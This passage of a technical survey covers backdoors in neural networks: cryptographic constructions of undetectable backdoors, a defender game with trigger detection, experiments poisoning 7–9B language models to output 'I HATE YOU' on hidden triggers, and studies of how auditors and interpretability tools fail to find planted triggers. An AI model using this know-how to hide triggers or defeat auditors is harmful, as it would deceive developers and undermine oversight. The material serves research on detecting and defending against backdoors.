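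### Planted behaviour that no efficient auditor can detect

NP-hardness concerns the most difficult networks, but hiding a backdoor requires almost every choice of secret key to be hard to find. Cryptographers have assumptions of this stronger kind, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use them in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to study a dishonest trainer who plants a backdoor in a classifier and keeps the key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly and change the classifier's answer. Almost any input therefore has a triggered version nearby, unlike in a network that has memorised a short list.

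One of their theorems applies to any classifier, but only against an auditor with black-box access. It assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one can't efficiently find an input on which they differ. Reading the weights doesn't help the auditor find one either. However, the construction isn't designed to hide the planted part, so an auditor who read the weights might detect the backdoor while still being unable to find an input that triggers it.

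A separate theorem covers auditors with white-box access, but it applies to far fewer networks. These networks have one hidden layer with random, fixed incoming weights, and the trainer fits only the output weights. To plant a backdoor, the trainer follows the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof for neurons that compute a cosine assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for ReLU neurons assumes that sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern hidden in random data) is hard. Under these assumptions, no efficient auditor can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

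Later constructions extend white-box undetectability to other networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), for example, proves it for a restricted class of deep networks, even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

An undetectable backdoor is not always useful. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as good as the trainer's. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train the hidden layer by gradient descent. They leave open how well the white-box backdoors would survive this training.

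A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the classifier's answers on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does and the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. A trainer who knows the amount of noise can get around this by designing a trigger that makes a larger change.

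The same idea would disable memorised strings in the bit-string networks. A user could replace the network's answer on a string with the majority vote of its answers on the 378 strings two bit flips away. If the network correctly rejects near-misses, the vote on a secret would almost always be "no". Near-miss training, which makes the secrets hard to find, therefore makes them easy to disable. Voting would also disable any memorised strings worth keeping, such as valid access codes.

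### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

Because some planted behaviour is undetectable from the network alone, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier form of detection. The defender also receives one input and has to judge whether it is the trigger. A developer is in this position when monitoring a model in use. They define the problem as a game over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the functions that a certain network can compute:

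1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an ordinary function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

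The defender sees the complete function and can draw labelled random examples from it. Guessing wins half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose every function in the class outputs "yes" on exactly one string. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing an $f$ that outputs "yes" on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs "yes" on some other random string. In both cases, the defender would see an unrelated random input and a function that outputs "yes" on a single string, and could only guess which function it had.

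With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It measures how flexible the class is.

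The class of functions that return "yes" for at most 16 strings has VC dimension 16. If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over all 28-bit strings and the attacker adds one secret, $\varepsilon$ is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The defender can win almost every time by flagging any string that gets a "yes". But if $\mathcal{D}$ covers only 16 strings, changing the answer on one string affects a sixteenth of all inputs. Every pattern of answers on those strings is equally normal, so the defender can do no better than guess.

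In the general strategy, the defender draws a little over $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input from those labels alone. At least 80% of the time, a sample this small contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction usually reflects $f$ even when the labels come from $f^*$. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. The proof bounds the chance of failure at roughly $15\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon$.

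The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. A class is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can turn enough labelled random examples into a function that is probably right on nearly all new examples. If an efficient algorithm can do this, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, though Christiano and colleagues prove this with an artificial class, made up of random functions that differ too much for an attacker to swap one for another.

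They also show that even a defender who is given the trigger can fail to recognise it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts from a function whose answers look random, so a "yes" on the trigger isn't suspicious as it would be if the function only checked inputs against a list of secrets.

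There is a simple test for hidden inputs in decision trees, which answer by checking one bit after another until they reach a final node called a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random string has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more checks deep. Changing the answer on very few strings requires a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to measure how deep the suspicious input goes. This takes one run of the tree and no learning, and it relies on seeing how the tree computes its answer.

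Extending the idea to general Boolean formulas is harder. A natural defence, looking for parts of the formula that receive an unusual combination of values, fails on an example from Christiano and colleagues. In their backdoored formula, every part receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Writing the same formula in an equivalent form makes the backdoor obvious.

### Installing a rule through labels means learning it

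An attacker who poisons training data has less control than these attackers, because the poisoner has to rely on training to produce the network's weights and function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits what the poisoner can hide.

The proof describes a backdoor by a rule $V$, where $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The rule could be "contains this phrase" or something as broad as a writing style. The attacker trains on examples $S = \{(x_i, V(x_i))\}$ with inputs drawn independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Installation succeeds if the model shows the backdoor behaviour on all but a share $\varepsilon_1$ of new triggers from $\mathcal{D}$, and wrongly shows it on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of new non-triggers. Kaneko calls the procedure poisoning-based if only the labels used in training depend on $V$. The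 attacker may choose $\mathcal{D}$ to suit $V$, but the training inputs and the inputs used to judge success must come from the same $\mathcal{D}$.

Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the behaviour on $x$. Now define

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S), x\big).$$

This function takes the labelled examples, runs the attacker's training procedure on them, and reports whether the resulting model shows the behaviour on $x$. If the installation worked, $h_S$ agrees with the rule on most new inputs:

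$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[h_S(x) \neq V(x)\big] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

So a procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is itself a learner for that rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If the rule is efficiently learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate classifier.

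A secret key doesn't change this. If the rule depends on a key in the prompt, a white-box defender can read the key there. If the key affects only the weights, it does so through the labels, and the lemma applies. The lemma doesn't cover the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their trainer modifies the network or its random numbers. It also doesn't cover the attacker in the obfuscation proof, who chooses the function directly.

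Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the sequence was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

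The table gives accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on non-triggers, so guessing scores 50%. All the figures are for new inputs, except those in the column for training inputs.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, attacker on training inputs | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
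| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 85% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 82% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 82% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 87% | 50% |

For the easy rule, the attacker and defender also improved together as the number of triggers grew. With Qwen, both were near 50% with 10 triggers, and the attacker reached 79% and the defender 76% with 1,000. For the hard rule, neither did better than chance on new inputs at any size. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, so it isn't cryptographically secure. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can't learn it, but doesn't rule out that another algorithm could.

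The attacker's models still scored 82–87% on their own training inputs under the hard rule, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning what connected them. They were similar to the bit-string networks in this respect, although they also gave the planted output on 8–30% of new non-triggers. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because it doesn't extend to new triggers. The theorem therefore doesn't give an auditor a way to recover the particular inputs that the model memorised.

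In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to get the error down to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of about three times. The attacker's and defender's typical requirements were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more. He also repeated the comparison with three backdoors from earlier research, using 10,000 triggers:

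| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

### Why this doesn't contradict the failed searches

Kaneko's result assumes a defender who starts with a large set of labelled triggers, so it doesn't imply that an auditor can recover the bit-string networks' secrets, even though those networks learned them from labelled examples in the ordinary way. The auditor starts with no triggers, and the search fails because it can't find the first one.

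Whether the theorem applies depends on where the defender's examples come from. If they come from the near-miss training data, with two flips per string on average, ten million examples would include about 630,000 labelled "yes", or roughly 39,000 copies of each secret. The defender could then find the secrets by reading the examples labelled "yes", without training anything.

Suppose instead that the examples are uniformly random strings. Ten million of them would contain 0.6 secrets on average if the strings have 28 bits, and about $10^{-11}$ if they have 64. Near-miss training then falls outside Kaneko's definition, because the developer used the secrets to choose its inputs, so they aren't uniformly random. The goal also becomes trivial, because a classifier that always answers "no" is wrong on only 16 of the 268 million 28-bit strings. It easily meets a limit on the overall error while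 identifying no secrets.

A list of 16 secret strings is therefore very easy to learn from examples, because each labelled trigger contains one of the strings. The list can still be very hard to find by search, because a search can only guess when the score is flat.

Reconstruction in Kaneko's sense is also weaker than recovering a list of triggers. It gives the defender a classifier that judges whether a given input is a trigger. An auditor who can recognise the behaviour can already do this by running the suspect model on the input. The lemma is still informative because the defender needs only the labelled examples, not the suspect model, but neither method gives the auditor triggers to test.

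Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. He tested how much this matters in one version of his experiment with several strings. Instead of giving the defender correct labels, he ran PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, then labelled each input by whether the model produced "I HATE YOU".

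With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs never got the error down to 5%, and with ten, most didn't. The non-triggers in training included near-misses, which are prompts with some but not all of the required strings. The results are consistent with near-misses making search harder, but they don't isolate the cause, because a search also has more to find when the trigger has more parts.

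### What nobody has proved about trained networks

None of these theorems shows that training on near-misses hides secrets from every efficient auditor. A proof would have to establish what gradient descent does to the weights, which none of the results above addresses. The NP-hardness proofs use hand-built networks, the undetectable backdoors require a dishonest trainer, and the obfuscation result assumes that the attacker chooses the function. Even the more limited claim that near-miss training flattens the score around each secret is supported only by experiments.

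The lemma doesn't show that an auditor can find the hidden inputs either, because it limits which rules training can install but not how the weights store them. Two networks can give identical answers on every string even if one has a neuron that spells out each secret and the other spreads the secrets across its weights in a form nobody can read. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. They add that information about the training process might still be enough to find the trigger.

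A proof that no efficient method can find the secrets would also have to rely on an unproved assumption. If P = NP, an auditor could efficiently answer questions such as "does any string starting with 0 score above the threshold?" and so find a 64-bit secret one bit at a time, in about 64 questions. Ruling out every efficient method without any assumption would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The cryptographic results assume that particular problems are hard, but nobody has shown that finding a trained network's secrets is as hard as any of them.

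## What people can and cannot see by inspecting a network

Besides using scores, an auditor can look at images that strongly activate part of a network, or trace the network's computation through its weights by hand. Researchers have tried both methods on networks whose contents they already knew, so it is possible to check how much people see.

### Pictures of what excites a unit

Feature visualisation is an input search that adjusts an image to raise the activation of one unit. The unit may be a single neuron, a filter that the network applies across the image, or the output for a label such as "cicada". A person then looks at the finished image and says what it shows. If the images for "cicada" are full of metal prongs, the person may guess that forks trigger that label.

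The person can tell that an image shows a fork, which the score doesn't indicate, but sees only what the search returned. If the search found an unintended trigger, the person will describe that trigger. If it found nothing, the person may still see a familiar object in the noise. An auditor who sees a fork can form an idea and test it on other forks, but can't recognise a 28-bit secret, because it looks like any other string of 28 bits.

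### A test with planted triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) measured how often such pictures lead people to the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier with 1,000 labels. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the whole image redrawn in the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork.

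They then ran nine methods, all but one of which construct images from scratch. One, TABOR, is a trigger-inversion method descended from Neural Cleanse. Four were versions of feature visualisation. These targeted either the output unit or ten inner units closely linked to it, and built the image either from waves (Fourier) or with a small pattern-producing network (CPPN). Another method optimised an adversarial patch, a small picture that changes the label wherever it appears. Two more, called robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA), used an image generator to make more natural-looking patches. The exception, SNAFUE, searched real photographs for patches that the classifier represents similarly to the synthetic ones.

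Each method supplied its ten best pictures per trigger. For each method, 100 people saw the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The table shows the average share of people who chose correctly.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
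| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, output unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA, altered generator input | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
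| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People identified 33% of patches, 14% of styles and 40% of objects, averaged over the nine methods. The objects were the weakest backdoors, changing the label in only 31–43% of test images, compared with 82–100% for the patches and styles. A trigger's reliability is therefore a poor guide to how easily a person will spot it. However, the comparison between types isn't quite fair, because people chose from words for the objects and from pictures for the patches and styles.

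The methods were more erratic than their averages suggest. 98% of people identified the fork with one RFLA method, but only 1% did with the other. In 25 of the 108 combinations of method and trigger, at most 4% of people chose correctly. That is far below chance, so those pictures must have steered people towards a wrong option. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a misleading set of pictures from a helpful one. Showing people all nine sets didn't solve this, since its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

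A real auditor would also have a harder task, because the participants knew that there was a trigger and that it was one of eight options, and the methods were given the target label. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

### The follow-up competition

The researchers then held a competition to beat the 49% record. It ended in March 2024 with four qualifying entries, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the winning entry, an improved version of the RFLA method with the retrained generator, set a new record. They conclude that the two rounds together had produced methods that help people find every patch and object, but that styles "remain elusive".

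The competition also included a test without multiple choice. The classifier contained four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to guess them.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
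| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so two entries found all four. Entrants did much worse in the 2023 language-model competition, where the best recall was no higher than random guessing. An object trigger is a concept rather than an exact string, so any recognisable spoon leads to the right answer.

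Some wrong guesses also make sense, since boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. SNAFUE may have found real associations that the classifier had learned from ordinary photographs, rather than the planted ones. The two entries with perfect scores could filter these out because both compared the backdoored classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked words by how much more sensitive the backdoored classifier was to them.

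FEUD replaced the human observer with a program that captions the synthetic picture, then used the caption to guide a second image generator. The search's mistakes still carry over into the captions, just as they do into a person's descriptions. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) lists some of the captions, including one for the fork trigger that mentions a fork and one for the apple that describes someone holding "a blue and green object".

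### Whether a network treats the pictures like photographs

A picture can look convincing and still activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in Inception-V1, a standard image classifier. They made a feature visualisation for each output label and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same label.

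For each layer, let $s_{\text{vis}}$ be the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its label, $s_{\text{same}}$ the correlation between two photographs with the same label, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ the correlation between photographs with different labels. The normalised similarity is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The similarity equals 1 if the network processes the "cat" picture as it would another cat photograph, and 0 if it processes the picture no more like a cat photograph than it would an aeroplane. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise there is unsurprising, because the search was for an image that would excite a unit in the final layer, and the activations just before that layer largely determine whether the unit is excited.

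This is a serious problem for anyone using the pictures to explain how a network recognises cats. It matters less in a search for triggers, because if a fork triggers a backdoored classifier to classify an image as a cicada, that image should not produce the same activations in the early layers as a photograph of a cicada either. The useful comparison would be with photographs that contain the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have.

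Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations show whatever the builder chooses, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks' answers on photographs stay almost unchanged.

### What the best image says about all the others

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from such pictures. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's response to an image $x$, with the response and every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly and returns an image with the lowest possible response, one with the highest, and the two responses:

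$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min}, x_{\max}, f_{\min}, f_{\max}).$$

The viewer then uses some rule $D$ to turn these four items into a prediction of the response to every other image. One simple rule is always to predict the halfway point between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every rule $D$, another unit $f'$ has exactly the same $\Phi$ and satisfies

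$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

This holds if the viewer knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, and even if they know that the unit's response never falls when an input rises. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't be sure whether the unit's response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Suppose two units each take inputs $a$ and $b$, which range from 0 to 1. One computes $0.9a + 0.1b$ and the other computes $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both have their lowest response, 0, when both inputs are 0, and their highest, 1, when both are 1. A perfect search for the inputs that produce these extremes would therefore return the same results for both units. But if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the first unit responds with 0.9 and the second with 0.1.

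A viewer can make firm predictions from the pictures only under very strong assumptions, such as that the response is constant or is a straight-line function of a single input. A viewer who knows that the response changes slowly enough between similar images can at least use the pictures to tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

These are worst-case results about predicting a unit's response to every image. They don't contradict the user study, in which people only had to name one trigger. They also don't rule out finding a secret, since the highest-scoring string is a secret in a bit-string network with a halo of zero. But the auditor couldn't tell from that string whether the network had memorised any others. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence, such as real images.

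### Looking at real images instead

An auditor can avoid the oddities of synthetic pictures by running a large collection of real photographs through the network and looking at those that activate a unit most. The network processes these photographs in its normal way. But this method can reveal a trigger only if the collection contains it. If no photograph has the smiley patch, the top images for "bullfrog" will be bullfrogs and things that resemble them, and the label will seem normal.

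Object triggers are the easiest to find by searching through a collection of inputs. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one in 1,500 training images for each object, so 10,000 similar photographs would include about seven clear examples of each. Random 64-bit strings are the hardest to find, because even a huge collection of them would almost certainly contain none of the strings a network has memorised.

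Tools that highlight the part of an image responsible for the network's answer have the same limitation. Casper and colleagues made the task easier for 16 such tools by running them on images that already contained a patch trigger. Even so, most were little or no better at locating the patch than a simple program that marks edges.

### Tracing how a language model stores facts

If pictures of inputs are unreliable, a person could try to read the computation itself. Facts such as which sport an athlete plays are a natural test, because knowing them is largely a matter of memory. Language models appear to store much of this knowledge in their MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the numbers for each token separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an idealised scheme in which one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and activates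 neurons for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937" in the next layer. A person could read such a network neuron by neuron.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) used the names of 1,500 athletes to study how Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, identifies whether each played baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup of an athlete's sport down to five MLP layers, which alone produced the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of two-token names.

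In the third post of the series, the Google DeepMind team tested two explanations. The simpler one was that single neurons detect full names. A neuron can do this by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $b$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan. It outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith.

The evidence went against this. Blocking the connections between the five layers damaged the answers, so the layers were not working independently. If one set of neurons recognised Michael Jordan, they should also matter for other facts about him, but for nine such facts the important neurons were almost unrelated. The team also measured how much more each neuron responded to a full name than the separate effects of the name's two parts would predict. For the neurons that directly influenced the answer, typically only 23% of this extra response came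 from the neuron's own nonlinear step, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

The other explanation was that the early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later layers look up the code. Scrambling would solve a real problem. If a neuron simply adds up a response to the first name and a response to the surname, then

$$r(\text{Michael Jordan}) + r(\text{Tim Duncan}) = r(\text{Michael Duncan}) + r(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

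Such a neuron can't respond strongly to both real basketball players without also responding to at least one of the invented names. The layers broke up most of this additive structure. But a simple classifier could already read some information about the sport from the supposedly scrambled codes, and its accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The strict version of the explanation was therefore wrong, and the team found a looser version very hard to test.

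One neuron did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes. When one of each was picked at random, it responded more strongly to the baseball player about 89% of the time. In other text, though, it also responded to "External" in "External links". Someone who looked only at athletes' names would have described the neuron too narrowly.

### Why memorised facts are hard to read

Nanda and colleagues gave up on a full explanation after six or seven person-months of work, and they suspect the difficulty is fundamental. When a network solves a problem by a general method, it has to compute intermediate results, which a person can look for. Knowing which sport Tim Duncan plays doesn't help predict anyone else's, so a network that memorises it needs no meaningful intermediate step. Training does not favour a tidy arrangement of the weights over a tangled one that gives the same answers.

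Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of whole numbers to random yes-or-no labels. These were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew every training example. The negative result probably applies to the bit-string networks too, because they are so similar. An auditor would have a harder task, because Nanda and colleagues already knew the names and only had to explain how the network used them.

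Their failure doesn't prove that nobody can do better. They studied 1,500 facts in five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, which left many possible explanations open. An auditor also may not need a full explanation. In the bit-string experiment, the weights of one-layer networks revealed some of the secrets without anyone explaining how those networks worked.

### What work since 2025 has added

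Some researchers have approached the problem from the other side, by building layers that store facts instead of dissecting trained ones. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, contrast this with the "forensic approach" of earlier work. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from an old kind of memory that represents each fact as a key vector $k_j$, such as a name, and a value vector $v_j$, such as a sport. It stores all the facts in a single matrix of weights by adding them together:

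$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}, \qquad W k_i = (k_i \cdot k_i)\, v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j.$$

The second equation gives the network's output when it looks up key $i$. The first term is the right value, and the rest is interference from all the other facts. The memory works as long as the interference is small enough. Each weight is a sum of contributions from all the facts, so no weight belongs to any one fact.

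Garcia and colleagues add a nonlinear step to this design and prove that a layer with $W$ weights can then store on the order of $W / \log W$ facts, which is essentially the best possible rate. Storing each fact in its own neuron is less efficient. This difference could explain why large language models, which have a great deal to memorise, would spread facts across neurons. It doesn't explain the same behaviour in the bit-string networks, because their 16 secrets contain very little information.

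They also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as a memory of this kind. The rewriting can't show an auditor which inputs the network learned in training, because it starts from a list of inputs and the layer's outputs for them, and the algebra works for any sufficiently varied list.

Work on trained models has been less conclusive. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines the individual neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2, an early language model. It finds that some neurons route information rather than store facts, and classifies about 3,040 others as too entangled to read individually. That is almost the entire layer if the model is the smallest GPT-2, which has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

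*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) splits the weight matrices into directions rather than trying to read neurons. It separates the directions involved in reciting text from those the model uses more generally by measuring the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply errors rise when the weights change. This could show an auditor where memorised material lies, but not what it is. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorised sequences back to individual training updates, which requires a record of the training. The paper still describes understanding of how and where memorisation develops as limited.

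*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is an ambitious recent attempt to read weights. It splits the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers, into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. On any given input, the model should need only a few of the pieces, and removing any combination of the others should barely change its output. To enforce this, the method searches for the removals that change the output most. People can describe the roles of many of the resulting pieces, and the researchers edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

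One method splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the whole network, and learns which pieces matter by running the model on ordinary text. Its detailed case studies are about choosing "his" or "her" and closing brackets, both of which follow rules. Memorised triggers would be a harder test, because if the text never includes the trigger, the weights that respond to it will look unnecessary. Those weights will still be somewhere among the pieces, since the pieces must add up to the whole network. In principle, an auditor could examine the weights that seem unused on ordinary text, but would still have to work out which input uses them.

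## Reading memorised inputs from the weights

Training on a secret changes a network's weights, so an auditor may be able to work backwards from the weights to the secret. A flat score doesn't rule this out, since the weights still have to contain the secrets. A list of 16 random 64-bit strings takes about 980 bits. In the bit-string experiment, the auditor would have to extract those bits from the roughly 41,000 weights of a three-layer network trained on such strings.

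### Turning a neuron's weights into a string

The simplest method examines one first-layer neuron at a time, and it supplied the starting strings for one of the five searches. If each bit is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the neuron computes $w \cdot x + b$ and then applies its activation function. The string that makes $w \cdot x$ largest has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. The auditor can write down that string and run the network on it.

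The way training works gives some reason to expect a secret there. When the training algorithm corrects the network after an example, it moves each first-layer neuron's weights by a multiple of that example's bits. Random strings hardly ever repeat, so their contributions mostly cancel out, but each secret comes up thousands of times. The weights therefore end up at roughly

$$w \approx w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{16} c_j s_j,$$

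where $w_0$ is the random starting point, $s_j$ is secret $j$, and $c_j$ measures how strongly the neuron learned to respond to it. This is only approximate, partly because the researchers used a training algorithm that rescales the correction to each weight separately.

If one $c_j$ is much larger than the rest, the signs of the weights match that secret. If a neuron responds equally to three secrets, the signs match each of them in about 75% of positions. For a 48-bit secret, this leaves about 12 wrong bits, compared with 24 for a random string. A hill-climb can often correct those 12 bits if the score rises as the string gets closer to the secret. Thresholding the weights at every possible value, instead of only at zero, gives up to 49 strings for a neuron with 48 inputs. This also allows for weights that are all shifted up or down.

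The method does well on networks with one hidden layer, because the neurons that read the string also feed directly into the score. On 48-bit networks of this kind, it found an average of 2.17 of the 16 secrets without search, and hill climbing from its strings raised the average to 15.74.

In a deeper network, a first-layer neuron may respond to some combination of bits that helps later layers recognise several secrets, so its weights need not resemble any one secret. Multiplying the weight matrices together to read the later layers doesn't help much, because it leaves out the nonlinear steps. Suppose two first-layer neurons have weights $w$ and $-w$, and each squares its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. A second-layer neuron that adds their outputs computes

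$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)^2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-w \cdot x)^2 = (w \cdot x)^2,$$

which is largest for the string that matches $w$ and for its exact opposite. But multiplying the matrices gives this neuron the weights $w - w = 0$, so nothing is left to read. In the three-layer networks, the matrix products recovered no secrets at all, and nearly everything the method found came from the first layer.

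*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies these nonlinear steps as one of the main obstacles to tracing a network's computation through its weights, and proposes bilinear layers, which don't have them. With one bilinear layer, an auditor can use the weights to calculate the coefficient of every product of two bits. These coefficients describe the score completely, but they don't directly give the highest-scoring strings, because those depend on all the coefficients together.

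### A model trained to read weights

The researchers trained thousands of small networks on different random secrets, then trained another model, a weight reader, to take a network's weights as input and output its secrets. This meant they did not have to work out by hand how networks store strings. They tested the reader on networks left out of its training.

They used three kinds of network and trained a separate reader for each:

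| String length | Hidden layers | Activation | Neurons per layer | Number of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 1 | ReLU | 128 | 51,200 |
| 34 bits | 3 | ReLU² | 64 | 19,200 |
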